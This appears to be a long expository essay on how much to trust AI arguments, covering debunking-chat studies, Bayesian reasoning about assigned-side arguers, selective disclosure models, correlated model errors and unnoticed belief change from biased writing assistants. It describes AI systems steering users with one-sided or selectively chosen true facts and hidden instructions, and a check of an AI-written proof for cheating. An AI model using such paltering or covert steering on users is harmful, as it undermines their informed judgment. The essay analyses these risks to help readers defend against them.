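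Decades of investigations and rebuttals support the case against an old conspiracy theory, and a model has learned from many of them. On an open question, it may have only a few conflicting reports, but it can write about them just as fluently.

### When a test on known cases carries over

People routinely trust instruments on unknown samples. Someone who wants to weigh a parcel can first test the scale with weights of one, two and five kilograms. If those readings are right, it is reasonable to believe a reading of three kilograms for the parcel, because the scale responded correctly to different weights, the parcel is within the range they covered, and nobody has adjusted the scale since.

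A model told to debunk everything would pass any test that used only false claims, just as a scale stuck at one kilogram would pass any test that used only one-kilogram weights.

An instrument can also be trustworthy outside the range where people have tested it, if they understand why it works. Early astronomers could check a telescope's view of ships and towers but not its view of the Moon. They still had good reason to believe what they saw there, because a lens bends light the same way wherever the light comes from. Nobody can explain nearly as well why a language model gets a particular question right, so trust in its answer to a new question should depend more on how closely that question resembles the ones it has been tested on.

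A model's success on settled questions is better evidence about open questions that are merely unanswered than about disputed ones. Suppose a model has classified thousands of skin photographs, and biopsies later confirmed nearly all its answers. Nobody knows the diagnosis for a new photograph from the same clinic, but the photograph comes from the same pool as the tested ones. The model's record is weaker evidence about a dispute that has divided dermatologists for twenty years, because that dispute comes from outside the pool.

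### True conspiracies and a model that changed sides

If the outcome of a debunking chat depended only on what the model was assigned to argue, the model should have talked people out of true theories as easily as false ones. Costello and colleagues checked this in the second experiment of their 2024 study, which analyzed data from 1,553 people. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate the plausibility of each participant's theory on a five-point scale. It rated the theories of only 1.2 percent of participants, about 19 people, as highly plausible. The researchers read these theories and found that all described real events, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on mind control.

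The table shows how much more belief changed in the debunking group than in the control group, for three of the five levels of plausibility:

| Plausibility, as rated by GPT-4 Turbo | Share of participants | Effect on belief, in points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1.2% | +6.5 | −39.4 to 52.5 |
| Second highest | 5.9% | −5.5 | −14.4 to 3.6 |
| Lowest | 30.3% | −16.3 | −21.2 to −11.4 |

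A defender of trust would hope for this pattern, but the top row is close to useless by itself because it is compatible with anything from debunking lowering belief in true conspiracies by 39 points to raising it by 52. Costello and colleagues also report that the effect on true conspiracies differed from the effect on the rest by 20.6 points (8.0 to 33.1). That interval is surprisingly narrow, since a comparison that includes a group of 19 should be at least as uncertain as the result for the 19 alone. These figures, like the study's other detailed figures, are provisional.

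As a second check in the first experiment, participants rated three true conspiracies alongside the 15 well-known theories that the researchers counted as false. The gap between belief in the true ones and belief in the false ones grew by 1.5 points more after debunking than after an unrelated chat (−0.04 to 2.95), a difference that could be due to chance. One of the theories counted as false would also be hard to rule out. It states that special interests suppress, or have at some time suppressed, technology for cheaper or cleaner energy.

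Even a precise version of the first result would not show what happens when the model is mistaken, which is the main danger on an open question. The model that argued with participants also decided which theories were plausible. If it argued weakly against MK Ultra, that would show that its arguments weaken when it already accepts a theory. A true theory that GPT-4 Turbo wrongly considered absurd would have ended up in the bottom row.

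GPT-5.2's frequent refusal to promote conspiracy theories is better evidence against the objection. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that it promoted the theory as instructed in only 21 percent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent, and in most of the rest it declined to argue for either side. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were false, compared with 41 to 89 percent for the other three models. In these conversations, the model's arguments tracked the truth because of its own behavior rather than its instructions.

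But because 91 percent of the theories were false, a model that opposed anything resembling a conspiracy theory would have behaved in much the same way. A test with equal numbers of real and invented conspiracies would distinguish a model that recognizes false theories from one that opposes them all, true or false.

### Theories about events a few days old

The debunking studies closest to an open question appear in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which covers the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The researchers ran each experiment within 11 days of the event, before anyone had written a thorough rebuttal of the theories about it. They analyzed data from 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the Trump shooting and 1,042 who held them about the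 Kirk shooting.

Half the participants talked with a version of Google's Gemini that had instructions to debunk their theory. A quarter read a list of facts about the shooting, and a quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. These are the effects of the debunking chat on belief in the participant's own theory, in points out of 100:

| Event | Compared with the unrelated chat | Compared with the list of facts |
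|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump | −7.0 | −5.6 |
| Killing of Kirk | −7.5 | −6.5 |

The effects are clear, but about half the size of those found in 2024 for older theories. More people quit during the debunking chat than in the other groups. To be cautious, the researchers counted everyone who quit as not having changed their mind.

Both shootings took place after the model's training data ended, so the researchers gave it notes compiled from major news organizations. They sorted the notes into confirmed facts, rumors already investigated and refuted, and open questions, such as the gunman's motive. In the first experiment, these notes were the model's only source of information about the shooting. In the second, it could also search the web to verify facts.

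The model argued differently when little was known. In the Trump conversations, the share of its sentences that used facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories, and the share that stressed how much remained unknown was 7.2 points higher. It also asked more questions and more often urged people to rely on credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the model argued much as it did about older theories, with somewhat more emphasis on the harm conspiracy theories do.

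Participants' answers also differed between the events. After the Trump conversations, they believed their own theories less but did not detectably trust the official explanation more. This was a sensible response, because there was hardly an official explanation to trust. After the Kirk conversations, trust in the official explanation rose by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated chat.

These results count against the idea that AI can debunk only what others have already debunked. They are weaker evidence that it can be trusted on open questions, because people had already separated the settled questions from the open ones. The model's instructions, for example, identified the motive as an open question. Someone who asks a chatbot about this morning's news does not have researchers preparing notes for it. Even with such notes, the model made the basic error of claiming that nobody had murdered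 Kirk in 34 conversations about him. Seven of these were with people in the main analysis, and excluding them, which leaves a sample of 1,035, does not meaningfully change the immediate effects.

Here too, the researchers chose which side the model argued. They acknowledge that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies, and hope that debunking would then fail, at least where evidence of the conspiracy is available. Such evidence is often unavailable in the first days. If the same experiment had been run in June 1972, a week after police caught five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, a model could have truthfully told a suspicious voter that there was no public proof of a cover-up by the president. Advice to wait for evidence would have been sound, but a model instructed to end the voter's belief would have been arguing against the truth.

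A general habit of doubt has the same drawback. Two months after the Trump experiment, the researchers surveyed 270 of the believers about a second attempt on his life. Those who had received the debunking had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about it. A similar follow-up after the Kirk experiment found no detectable effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church. If debunking does make people warier of new conspiracy theories, it will protect them from most such theories but also make them slower to recognize a real conspiracy.

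### What remains for moral questions

Researchers can check an AI's answer about a gunman's motive if new evidence appears, but no such evidence will show whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people. A good record on factual questions is still some reason to trust a model's moral arguments, because those arguments contain factual claims and logical steps. A model with a good record on criminology deserves some trust on whether the death penalty deters murder, but that record is no guide to whether the state may execute people if doing so deters murder.

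Checking models against moral judgments that almost everyone accepts is not enough to show which model to follow on disputed questions. Lyu and colleagues, for example, used two models to push people toward opposite principles. Suppose one argues strictly from rules and the other strictly from consequences. They would agree on the ten dilemmas where both principles condemn the harm and contradict each other on the other ten. Their records on the easy dilemmas would be identical, so no one could use them to decide which model to follow on the hard ones.

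A model trained on modern writing has already learned the accepted answers to moral questions that people once disputed and have since settled, such as whether slavery is wrong. This limits what such questions can show, although they look more promising as a test. A model's condemnation of slavery doesn't show that it would have condemned slavery in 1750, or that it can recognize the moral errors of the present.

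Philosophers have a similar problem with their own judgments. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* describes critics who argue that nobody can calibrate intuitions about philosophical cases, so distortions in human thinking may shape the theories built on those intuitions. Choosing a moral expert to supply the answers doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Cholbi argues that who counts as a moral expert depends on which moral theory one accepts. A utilitarian and a believer in strict moral rules would therefore grade the same chatbot differently.

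This may be partly why people who readily take a doctor's word about a drug hesitate to take anyone's word about right and wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the hesitation by comparing moral deference with deference to a peer, someone no better placed to know the answer. A track record normally shows that a speaker is better placed, but on contested moral questions an AI can't have one that everybody accepts.

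People can test the argument itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method in which people compare a moral principle with their other beliefs and revise whichever fits worst, until all of them are coherent. If a chatbot has persuaded someone that only consequences matter, they can ask whether they also accept that a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to save five with the organs. If they can't accept it, they have a reason to doubt the principle, and that reason doesn't depend on trusting the AI.

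Two people can reach coherent but opposite views in this way, so coherence can't show who is right as an answer key would. The test also works only while the beliefs a person checks against are their own. If the same chatbot has already spent an hour softening their view of the surgeon, the principle will seem to fit.

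## How much an unrefuted argument is worth from a speaker who can argue any side

When someone can't find a flaw in an AI's argument, how far that should change their mind depends on how often the AI would produce an argument they couldn't refute if its claim were false.

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising beliefs in light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule in its odds form is:

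odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 20 percent likely (odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25), and a company has told an AI to argue for it. Suppose also that the reader would fail to refute the AI's argument 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. An unrefuted argument then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the odds to 0.28 and the reader's belief to about 22 percent.

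Now suppose that nobody assigns the AI a side. It argues for whichever side it judges right, and it judges correctly 90 percent of the time. It will argue for 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, so its choice has a likelihood ratio of 9. That choice takes the reader from 20 percent to about 69 percent before they have read a word of the argument. Counting 1,000 such claims gives the same results:

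| | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| AI argues for every claim as instructed, and the reader can't refute it | 180 | 640 | 22% |
| AI chooses its side and argues for the claim | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| AI chooses its side, and the reader can't refute its argument | 162 | 64 | 72% |

Most of the information comes from which side the speaker chose to argue. That choice supplies about 3.2 bits of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds, and the unrefuted argument supplies 0.17.

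The 80 percent figure reflects the AI's skill. A clumsy speaker might make an unanswerable case for 60 percent of true claims but only 10 percent of false ones. An unanswerable case from that speaker would have a ratio of 6 and raise the reader's confidence in the claim to 60 percent. Skill at defending falsehoods therefore makes a speaker's arguments weaker evidence. The invented ratio of 1.125 is close to the 1.14 from the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues.

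Refuting an argument is more informative than failing to refute it. The reader would refute the assigned AI's argument 10 percent of the time if the claim were true and 20 percent if it were false, so a refutation halves the odds that the claim is true and lowers the reader's belief in it to 11 percent.

The reader also has to be confident that nobody told the AI which side to argue. If there is a 10 percent chance that hidden instructions made it argue for the claim, the reader's confidence in the claim after hearing the argument should be only 54 percent instead of 69. If the chance is 50 percent, their confidence should be only 30 percent.

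### The clever arguer and the curious inquirer

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) makes the same point with a story in *The Bottom Line*, a blog essay on reasoning. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and a box with certain signs, such as a blue stamp, is more likely to be the right one. The boxes' owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favors box B.

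A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs on both boxes, works out the probabilities and writes the result at the bottom. The inquirer's sheet may end with much the same conclusion as the arguer's, but the inquirer would have reached a different one if the signs had been different. The arguer's conclusion depends only on which owner paid more.

Which owner paid more for the arguer could still be informative. As *The Bottom Line* points out, owners with a good case may be keener to hire one, or owners who fear that their box is empty may bid higher. Who instructs an AI matters in the same way, since the debunking researchers' choice of side was good evidence and a campaign's is not.

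### True statements that someone has selected

A clever arguer's conclusion may be worthless even when the facts they cite are true. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks how a listener should respond to an arguer who cannot lie but can leave things out. He answers that the listener should consider both the facts and how the speaker chose which ones to mention.

The essay's example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. The essay says the probability that the coin favors heads could then be almost anything. These are the results for three ways of choosing what to report:

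| How the speaker chooses what to report | Probability that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|
| Picks those three tosses in advance and reports how they land | 89% |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 6% |

The report is true in every row. In the last row, the listener can infer that the other seven tosses were tails. An AI that has to argue one side with accurate facts is most like the speaker in the middle row, because on most subjects it can find a few facts that support its side.

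The arguments a speaker fails to produce also matter. In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky says that belief in box B should rise as the arguer lists signs, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because stopping shows that there are no more. Another commenter adds that belief should not change if the case is only as good as one would expect this speaker to make from balanced evidence. Stopping is harder to use as a signal with a language model, which can always add another paragraph, so a reader would have to notice when it runs out of strong points. That takes some knowledge of the subject.

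### What a skeptical listener can infer

A listener can sometimes infer everything a speaker has left out. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom considered a salesperson who has several pieces of information about a product and wants to sell as much of it as possible. The salesperson may conceal information but can't misreport it.

Suppose the information is a safety rating from one to five stars. A salesperson with a five-star product will show the rating. A buyer who sees no rating can therefore rule out five stars, which gives a salesperson with a four-star product a reason to show the rating too. The same reasoning applies to three stars and then to two, so a buyer who sees no rating can conclude that the product has one star. Milgrom proved that if buyers treat anything withheld as bad news, the salesperson's best strategy is to disclose everything that matters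 to the purchase.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The salesperson can't state anything false.
- The buyer can tell when the salesperson is withholding something.
- The buyer knows what the salesperson wants and reasons correctly about it.
- The salesperson can report every fact at no cost, and the buyer can take them all in.

Milgrom also relaxed the last assumption by letting the buyer take in only a limited number of facts. The salesperson then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. The same assumption is sensible in a short conversation with a campaign's chatbot, if the chatbot's facts are accurate. Someone who hears four good points for a policy should assume that a fifth would have been weaker.

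The harder assumption to meet is that the listener can tell when something is missing. A car buyer knows that safety ratings exist, but few voters know how many studies there are of the minimum wage. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Stewart (2025) studies a speaker who gathers evidence privately and discloses only some of it to a listener who doesn't know how much the speaker could have gathered. Under general conditions, this speaker can do as well as one who is free to design the evidence.

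### Designing the evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a speaker can gain by choosing how evidence is gathered. In its example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its full result.

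A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (3/7) = 7/3, which raises the odds of guilt from 3/7 to exactly 1, enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

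The judge's beliefs are correct throughout, since half of the people the investigation implicates are guilty. Milgrom's skepticism wouldn't help, because the prosecutor has no better evidence to hide. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the speaker openly chooses how much to find out and then discloses verifiable results selectively. A company could do something similar by deciding which studies its chatbot may search. The chatbot could then report them all accurately and still lead users to the company's preferred decision more often than a full search would.

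Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor commits to an investigation, the judge knows what kind it was, and the prosecutor can't distort or conceal the result. Chatbot users can seldom see how the chatbot's owner selected the evidence, so they may be worse off than this judge.

### When the speaker can invent evidence

Neither Milgrom's result nor Kamenica and Gentzkow's holds if the speaker can freely invent evidence. A salesperson with a one-star product would claim five stars, and a prosecutor who could forge an investigation's result would report guilt every time, so listeners would learn nothing from either claim.

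Frechette (2017) sorts models of persuasion by whether the listener can verify what the speaker reports and whether the speaker commits in advance to a way of reporting. The listener can verify reports in Milgrom's model, and the speaker commits in Kamenica and Gentzkow's. Economists call communication with neither feature cheap talk. An AI that may lie is engaged in cheap talk when its listener checks nothing. If the AI would make the same argument whether or not its claim were true, the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing it should not change the listener's confidence in the claim.

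Real cases often fall in between. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyzes a central bank whose official report a political leader can sometimes replace with any message, without readers knowing. The same reasoning applies to the prosecutor. If he could secretly replace the result more than three-sevenths of the time (about 43 percent), an incriminating report could never make guilt as likely as innocence, however good the investigation, and the judge should acquit everyone.

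Limits on lying can restore some of the listener's power. In the model in *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), the speaker has only a limited ability to misreport, and a fully skeptical listener learns everything the speaker found. A truth constraint on an AI is a similar limit, but it satisfies only one of Milgrom's assumptions because it doesn't help people notice what the AI has left out.

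### Arguments whose steps a reader can check

The main objection to this reasoning is that it treats an argument as testimony, as if the only evidence were that an AI had produced it. The reader can also examine the argument's premises and steps.

Yudkowsky agrees that a source's bias doesn't justify ignoring what it points out. If the cleverest arguer in the world mentions that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* adds that people who dislike an argument have usually already taken into account the best points on their own side, so a new fact against their view should lower their confidence even if someone selected it.

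Checking increases the likelihood ratio because a false claim is less likely than a true one to survive it. In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if every premise is true and every step is valid. An argument for a false conclusion therefore has a fault somewhere. Suppose the assigned AI's argument has ten steps, and exactly one is faulty if the claim is false. The reader picks steps at random and always recognizes a faulty one when checking it. If the reader finds no fault, the results are:

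| Steps checked | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.125 | 22% |
| 5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 8 | 5.6 | 58% |
| 9 | 11.25 | 74% |
| 10 | unlimited | 100% |

Checking half the steps doesn't help much, because the fault could be in the other half. It helps even less if the AI can guess which steps people will check and keep those accurate. Even a reader who checks all ten steps reaches only 74 percent if they have a 10 percent chance of missing the fault.

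Machine-checked mathematics is the extreme case. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this reduces the need for mathematicians to check proofs repeatedly by hand. Leonardo de Moura (2025), who created Lean, explains that the part of Lean that checks proofs is small, and that anyone who distrusts it can export a proof to another checker or write one themselves.

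It then hardly matters who the speaker is. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it had written its results fully in Lean. A reader doesn't have to trust OpenAI or its model to accept the results. Suppose an AI with an assigned side can prove only 10 percent of true claims, and a bug lets a false proof through for one false claim in 10,000. A proof that passes the check still has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 20 percent to 99.6 percent.

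Even a machine-checked proof requires some trust, because the reader has to confirm that the formal statement means what it seems to mean and that the checker has no exploitable bug. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked for cheating in an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An AI agent searched the proof's 13 million lines for anything other than definitions and proofs and found about 100 lines, which Buzzard read and judged harmless. He considers it extremely unlikely that the AI exploited a bug to finish the proof.

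Most moral and political arguments fall far short of this standard. Consider an AI that argues for a $15 minimum wage by citing studies that found few job losses. A reader can look up the studies but may not know whether the results apply to a poorer region or a larger increase. They would also have to decide how many lost jobs are acceptable in exchange for higher pay, which they can't look up. If they can check only half of ten steps, the table above puts them at 36 percent at best.

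Most political arguments, unlike valid proofs, are not deductive, so a new fact can overturn one without making any of its statements false. A reader who confirms every study an AI cites in favor of a policy may still not know about three others that found large job losses. Checking such an argument therefore has to include searching for what the AI left out.

### Asking the AI to argue the other side

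A reader can begin that search by asking the AI for the opposite case. Suppose the assigned AI has argued for the claim, and the reader, still unable to refute it, now asks for an argument against it. With the same success rates of 90 percent for the true side and 80 percent for the false one, the results are:

| Result | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reader can't refute either argument | 1 | 20% |
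| Reader refutes only the argument against the claim | 2.25 | 36% |

If the AI's arguments for both sides hold up, they cancel out. This AI can make either side sound right, so the reader should go back to their original belief. If the opposing argument fails, its failure is stronger evidence for the first side than the first argument's success was.

These numbers apply only if the AI puts equal effort into both sides. A campaign's chatbot may present a weak opposing case, and a model's training may keep it from fully defending an unpopular view, whether or not that view is true. In either situation, a weak opposing case is poor evidence that the original argument is right, and it is better to ask a general-purpose chatbot in a new conversation. The test also fails if the AI invents facts for both sides.

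The opposing case is most useful for the facts it contains. Courts rely on the same idea when they let the prosecution and the defense each present evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* says two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes to choose between, but warns that many real problems have more than two sides. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested speakers usually isn't enough to inform an unsophisticated listener, but can be if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed and the listener can verify their information. A single AI arguing both sides has no such opposing interests, so the reader should ask it for specific facts that count against its first argument and then check them.

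A related test is to ask a model about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of asking whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both has made a mistake, and you can tell without knowing any arithmetic. But a model that gets both questions wrong is still consistent and will pass, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model is right.

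### Asking several systems

A reader can also ask a second AI the same question. Suppose each AI chooses which side to argue and is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If both say the claim is true, the combined likelihood ratio is 9 × 9 = 81, which raises the reader's probability that the claim is true from 20 percent to 95 percent.

Shared errors reduce this. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two systems accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

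p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two systems each accept 10 percent of false claims, the share they both accept is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That share is 1 percent if their errors are independent and 10 percent if they always make the same mistakes.

Measured correlations are well above zero. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 for the written answers of pairs drawn from 15 models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 for nine models from seven companies. If errors on true claims have the same correlation, the second AI's agreement has these effects:

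| Correlation between errors | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 26 | 86% |
| 0.39 | 19 | 82% |
| 1 | 9 | 69% |

A second opinion is therefore still worth having, but further ones add little. Kohli's models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would not exceed about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Human panels were roughly twice as independent. However, the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many items, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings.

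Choosing systems from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair. Shared training texts can give models from different companies the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

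Asking the same system again is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), models answered hard questions 50 times each. In one set of results on graduate-level science, the answers were highly consistent in 77 percent of cases, but 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong.

Agreement between AI systems is more informative when they rely on different evidence, such as court records for one and survey data for the other, and the reader can confirm that both sources exist. It is less informative when both cite the same article, when the question repeats a common misconception, or when the reader's wording has pushed them toward one side. On moral questions, systems may agree only because their developers trained them to give similar answers.

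If the second AI disagrees with the first and is equally accurate, the two verdicts cancel out and the reader's estimate returns to 20 percent, however strongly the systems' errors are correlated. Someone persuaded by one AI can therefore learn more from a second AI that disagrees than from one that agrees.

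## Whether people notice that an AI has changed their minds

A reader who can't refute either of an AI's opposing arguments can return to their original belief only if they notice that it has changed and remember what it was. Many everyday defenses against persuasion also depend on noticing the change. For example, someone who plans to stop reading once a chatbot starts to sway them can't follow that plan if they can't tell when that happens.

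What people report can differ from how an AI has affected them. Their beliefs may have changed more than they realize. They may also report a change that doesn't affect what they do, as when someone says a chatbot persuaded them to support a cause but does nothing for it. Conversely, a chatbot can get people to act without changing their opinion.

### Misremembering an earlier opinion

Psychologists were studying whether people notice changes in their own views long before chatbots existed. In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell found that students who had written essays against their own views misremembered what those views had been. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes a similar experiment from 1973. High school students discussed busing, the policy of sending pupils to more distant schools to integrate them racially. Everyone in a group held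 the same view, except for one person whom the researchers had told to argue the opposite. The students moved toward that person's view, then recalled their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than they had been.

Wolfe and Williams looked for the same error in beliefs about a research question. At the start of a semester, students rated on a nine-point scale whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 students with clear opinions read nearly 2,000 words arguing for one side. They then rated the claim again and tried to recall their first rating. They tended to remember it as closer to their new belief than it had been, regardless of how well they had understood the text.

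A student who moves from 8 to 5 but remembers starting at 6 would report a change of one point instead of three. Jarrett's article on the study, *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change* (2017), concludes that people tend to underestimate how much a convincing article has swayed them.

In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross explained such errors by arguing that people work out what they used to think from what they think now and how likely that kind of opinion is to have changed. If they assume that their opinions are stable, they will remember the old one as much like the new one.

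Wolfe and Williams asked students to recall their old rating rather than simply asking whether they had changed their minds, because nobody can answer that accurately without remembering the old rating. Several earlier studies did ask people whether they had changed their minds, and the answers matched the measured changes only inconsistently.

Few people would remember a number they picked on a survey seven weeks earlier. Someone who has just finished a ten-minute chat is more likely to remember, so the older research probably applies more to people looking back on months of chatbot use than to participants at the end of an experiment.

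### Writing with a biased assistant

Much of the AI evidence on the first gap comes from writing assistants, which suggest the next words as a person types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Afterward, 45 percent of people whose assistant favored social media said it is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone.

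The researchers also asked people with an assistant what they had made of it:

| | Assistant shared their view | Assistant opposed their view |
|---|---|---|
| Said it inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |
| Said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's opinion and of its influence. The evidence is stronger that they were unaware of its opinion. Independent raters judged that 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side, so people who called the suggestions balanced were mistaken. But the question they answered was imprecise, because someone can find a one-sided suggestion reasonable.

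The second part doesn't follow from these figures. The favorable assistant raised the share of people who approved of social media by ten percentage points. One person in ten changing their answer would be enough to do that, in which case most of the people who denied any influence on their opinion would have been right. The question was also about the argument in their post, not their opinion.

According to the paper's methods, participants also reported at the end what they had thought of social media before the task. Because the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, the groups should have started with about the same opinions and reported about the same memories of them. But the assistants shifted these recalled opinions by 0.14 standard deviations, while current opinions shifted by about 0.2 in each direction. Memories moved about a third as far as opinions if the 0.14 compares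 the two assistants with each other, or about two-thirds as far if it compares them with writing alone.

Although Jakesch and colleagues mention this only as a flaw in a control variable, Bem and McConnell's result would predict it, and it appeared within minutes. But the effect is small, and people who answered both questions in one survey may have wanted to look consistent.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how such influence goes unnoticed. They gave 19 people the same writing task with a biased assistant, then interviewed each person while replaying the session. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had decided what to say next. Writers stopped composing and began checking whether they agreed with the suggestion. They felt in full control because they could always reject the text or change it later.

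A writer who asks "do I agree with this?" will catch a suggestion that seems false, but won't learn from the answer that the assistant has chosen the subject. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". In 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, Bhat and colleagues found that people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, and not only because they accepted the suggested text. The influence resembles paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, since a writer can approve every sentence and still end up with a one-sided selection.

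Some of the 19 participants did notice. One remarked on how positive the suggestions were and knew not to use them. Another said, "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance", and did not mind. However, that participant said this while watching a replay, and few people can review their own thinking that way.

Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on both studies, and his colleagues later tested biased suggestions on issues such as the death penalty. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, people's attitudes moved toward the assistant's side even if they used none of its text. Participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own thinking. The researchers warned some people beforehand that the AI would be biased and told others afterward, but both groups' attitudes still shifted. People who hear such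 a warning know the suggestions are slanted but still have to work out which of their own thoughts the suggestions prompted.

### Judging a chatbot's influence

A chatbot that openly argues should be easier to notice than an assistant that finishes sentences. Teng and colleagues, whose chatbot shifted ratings of everyday wrongs, conclude that people were largely unaware of the persuasion attempt. They base this on how convincing and how likable participants rated the chatbot after each conversation. The persuasive chatbot's scores did not differ significantly from those of a chatbot that discussed neutral subjects (p = 0.434 for convincing, 0.119 for likable).

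These ratings measure awareness only indirectly, because participants did not have to say whether the chatbot had tried to change their views or whether it had succeeded. It is also unclear whether noticing would raise or lower the scores. A participant who thought the chatbot had a point might rate it as more convincing, while one who thought it was trying to sway them might rate it as less convincing, and the two would cancel out. Participants may also find a chatbot that talks sensibly about cats and dogs convincing, simply because it is believable. The study was also small enough to have missed a modest difference.

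In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans each judged 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions. They rated each statement from 0 to 100, read a short reply from an AI, and rated the statement again. They also said which side the AI had taken and how much it had influenced their decision.

People misidentified the AI's side only 9.8 percent of the time. When they did, they moved away from its real position 75 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when they identified it correctly. Most of them were probably moving toward the position they thought the AI held. They might correctly report that the AI had influenced them and still be wrong about what it had argued.

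Their sense of being influenced was not arbitrary either. It rose and fell with the measured change:

| | Average shift toward the AI's side, in points | Influence people felt, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| AI sounded unsure | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| AI used a neutral tone | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| AI sounded certain | 13.2 | 61.9 |

The two columns use different units, so they can't show whether people overestimated or underestimated the AI's influence. The design also made that influence easy to judge, because people's first rating stayed marked on the scale while they chose the second. Anyone who changed their mind could see how far they had moved, whereas people outside an experiment have no such record of their earlier view.

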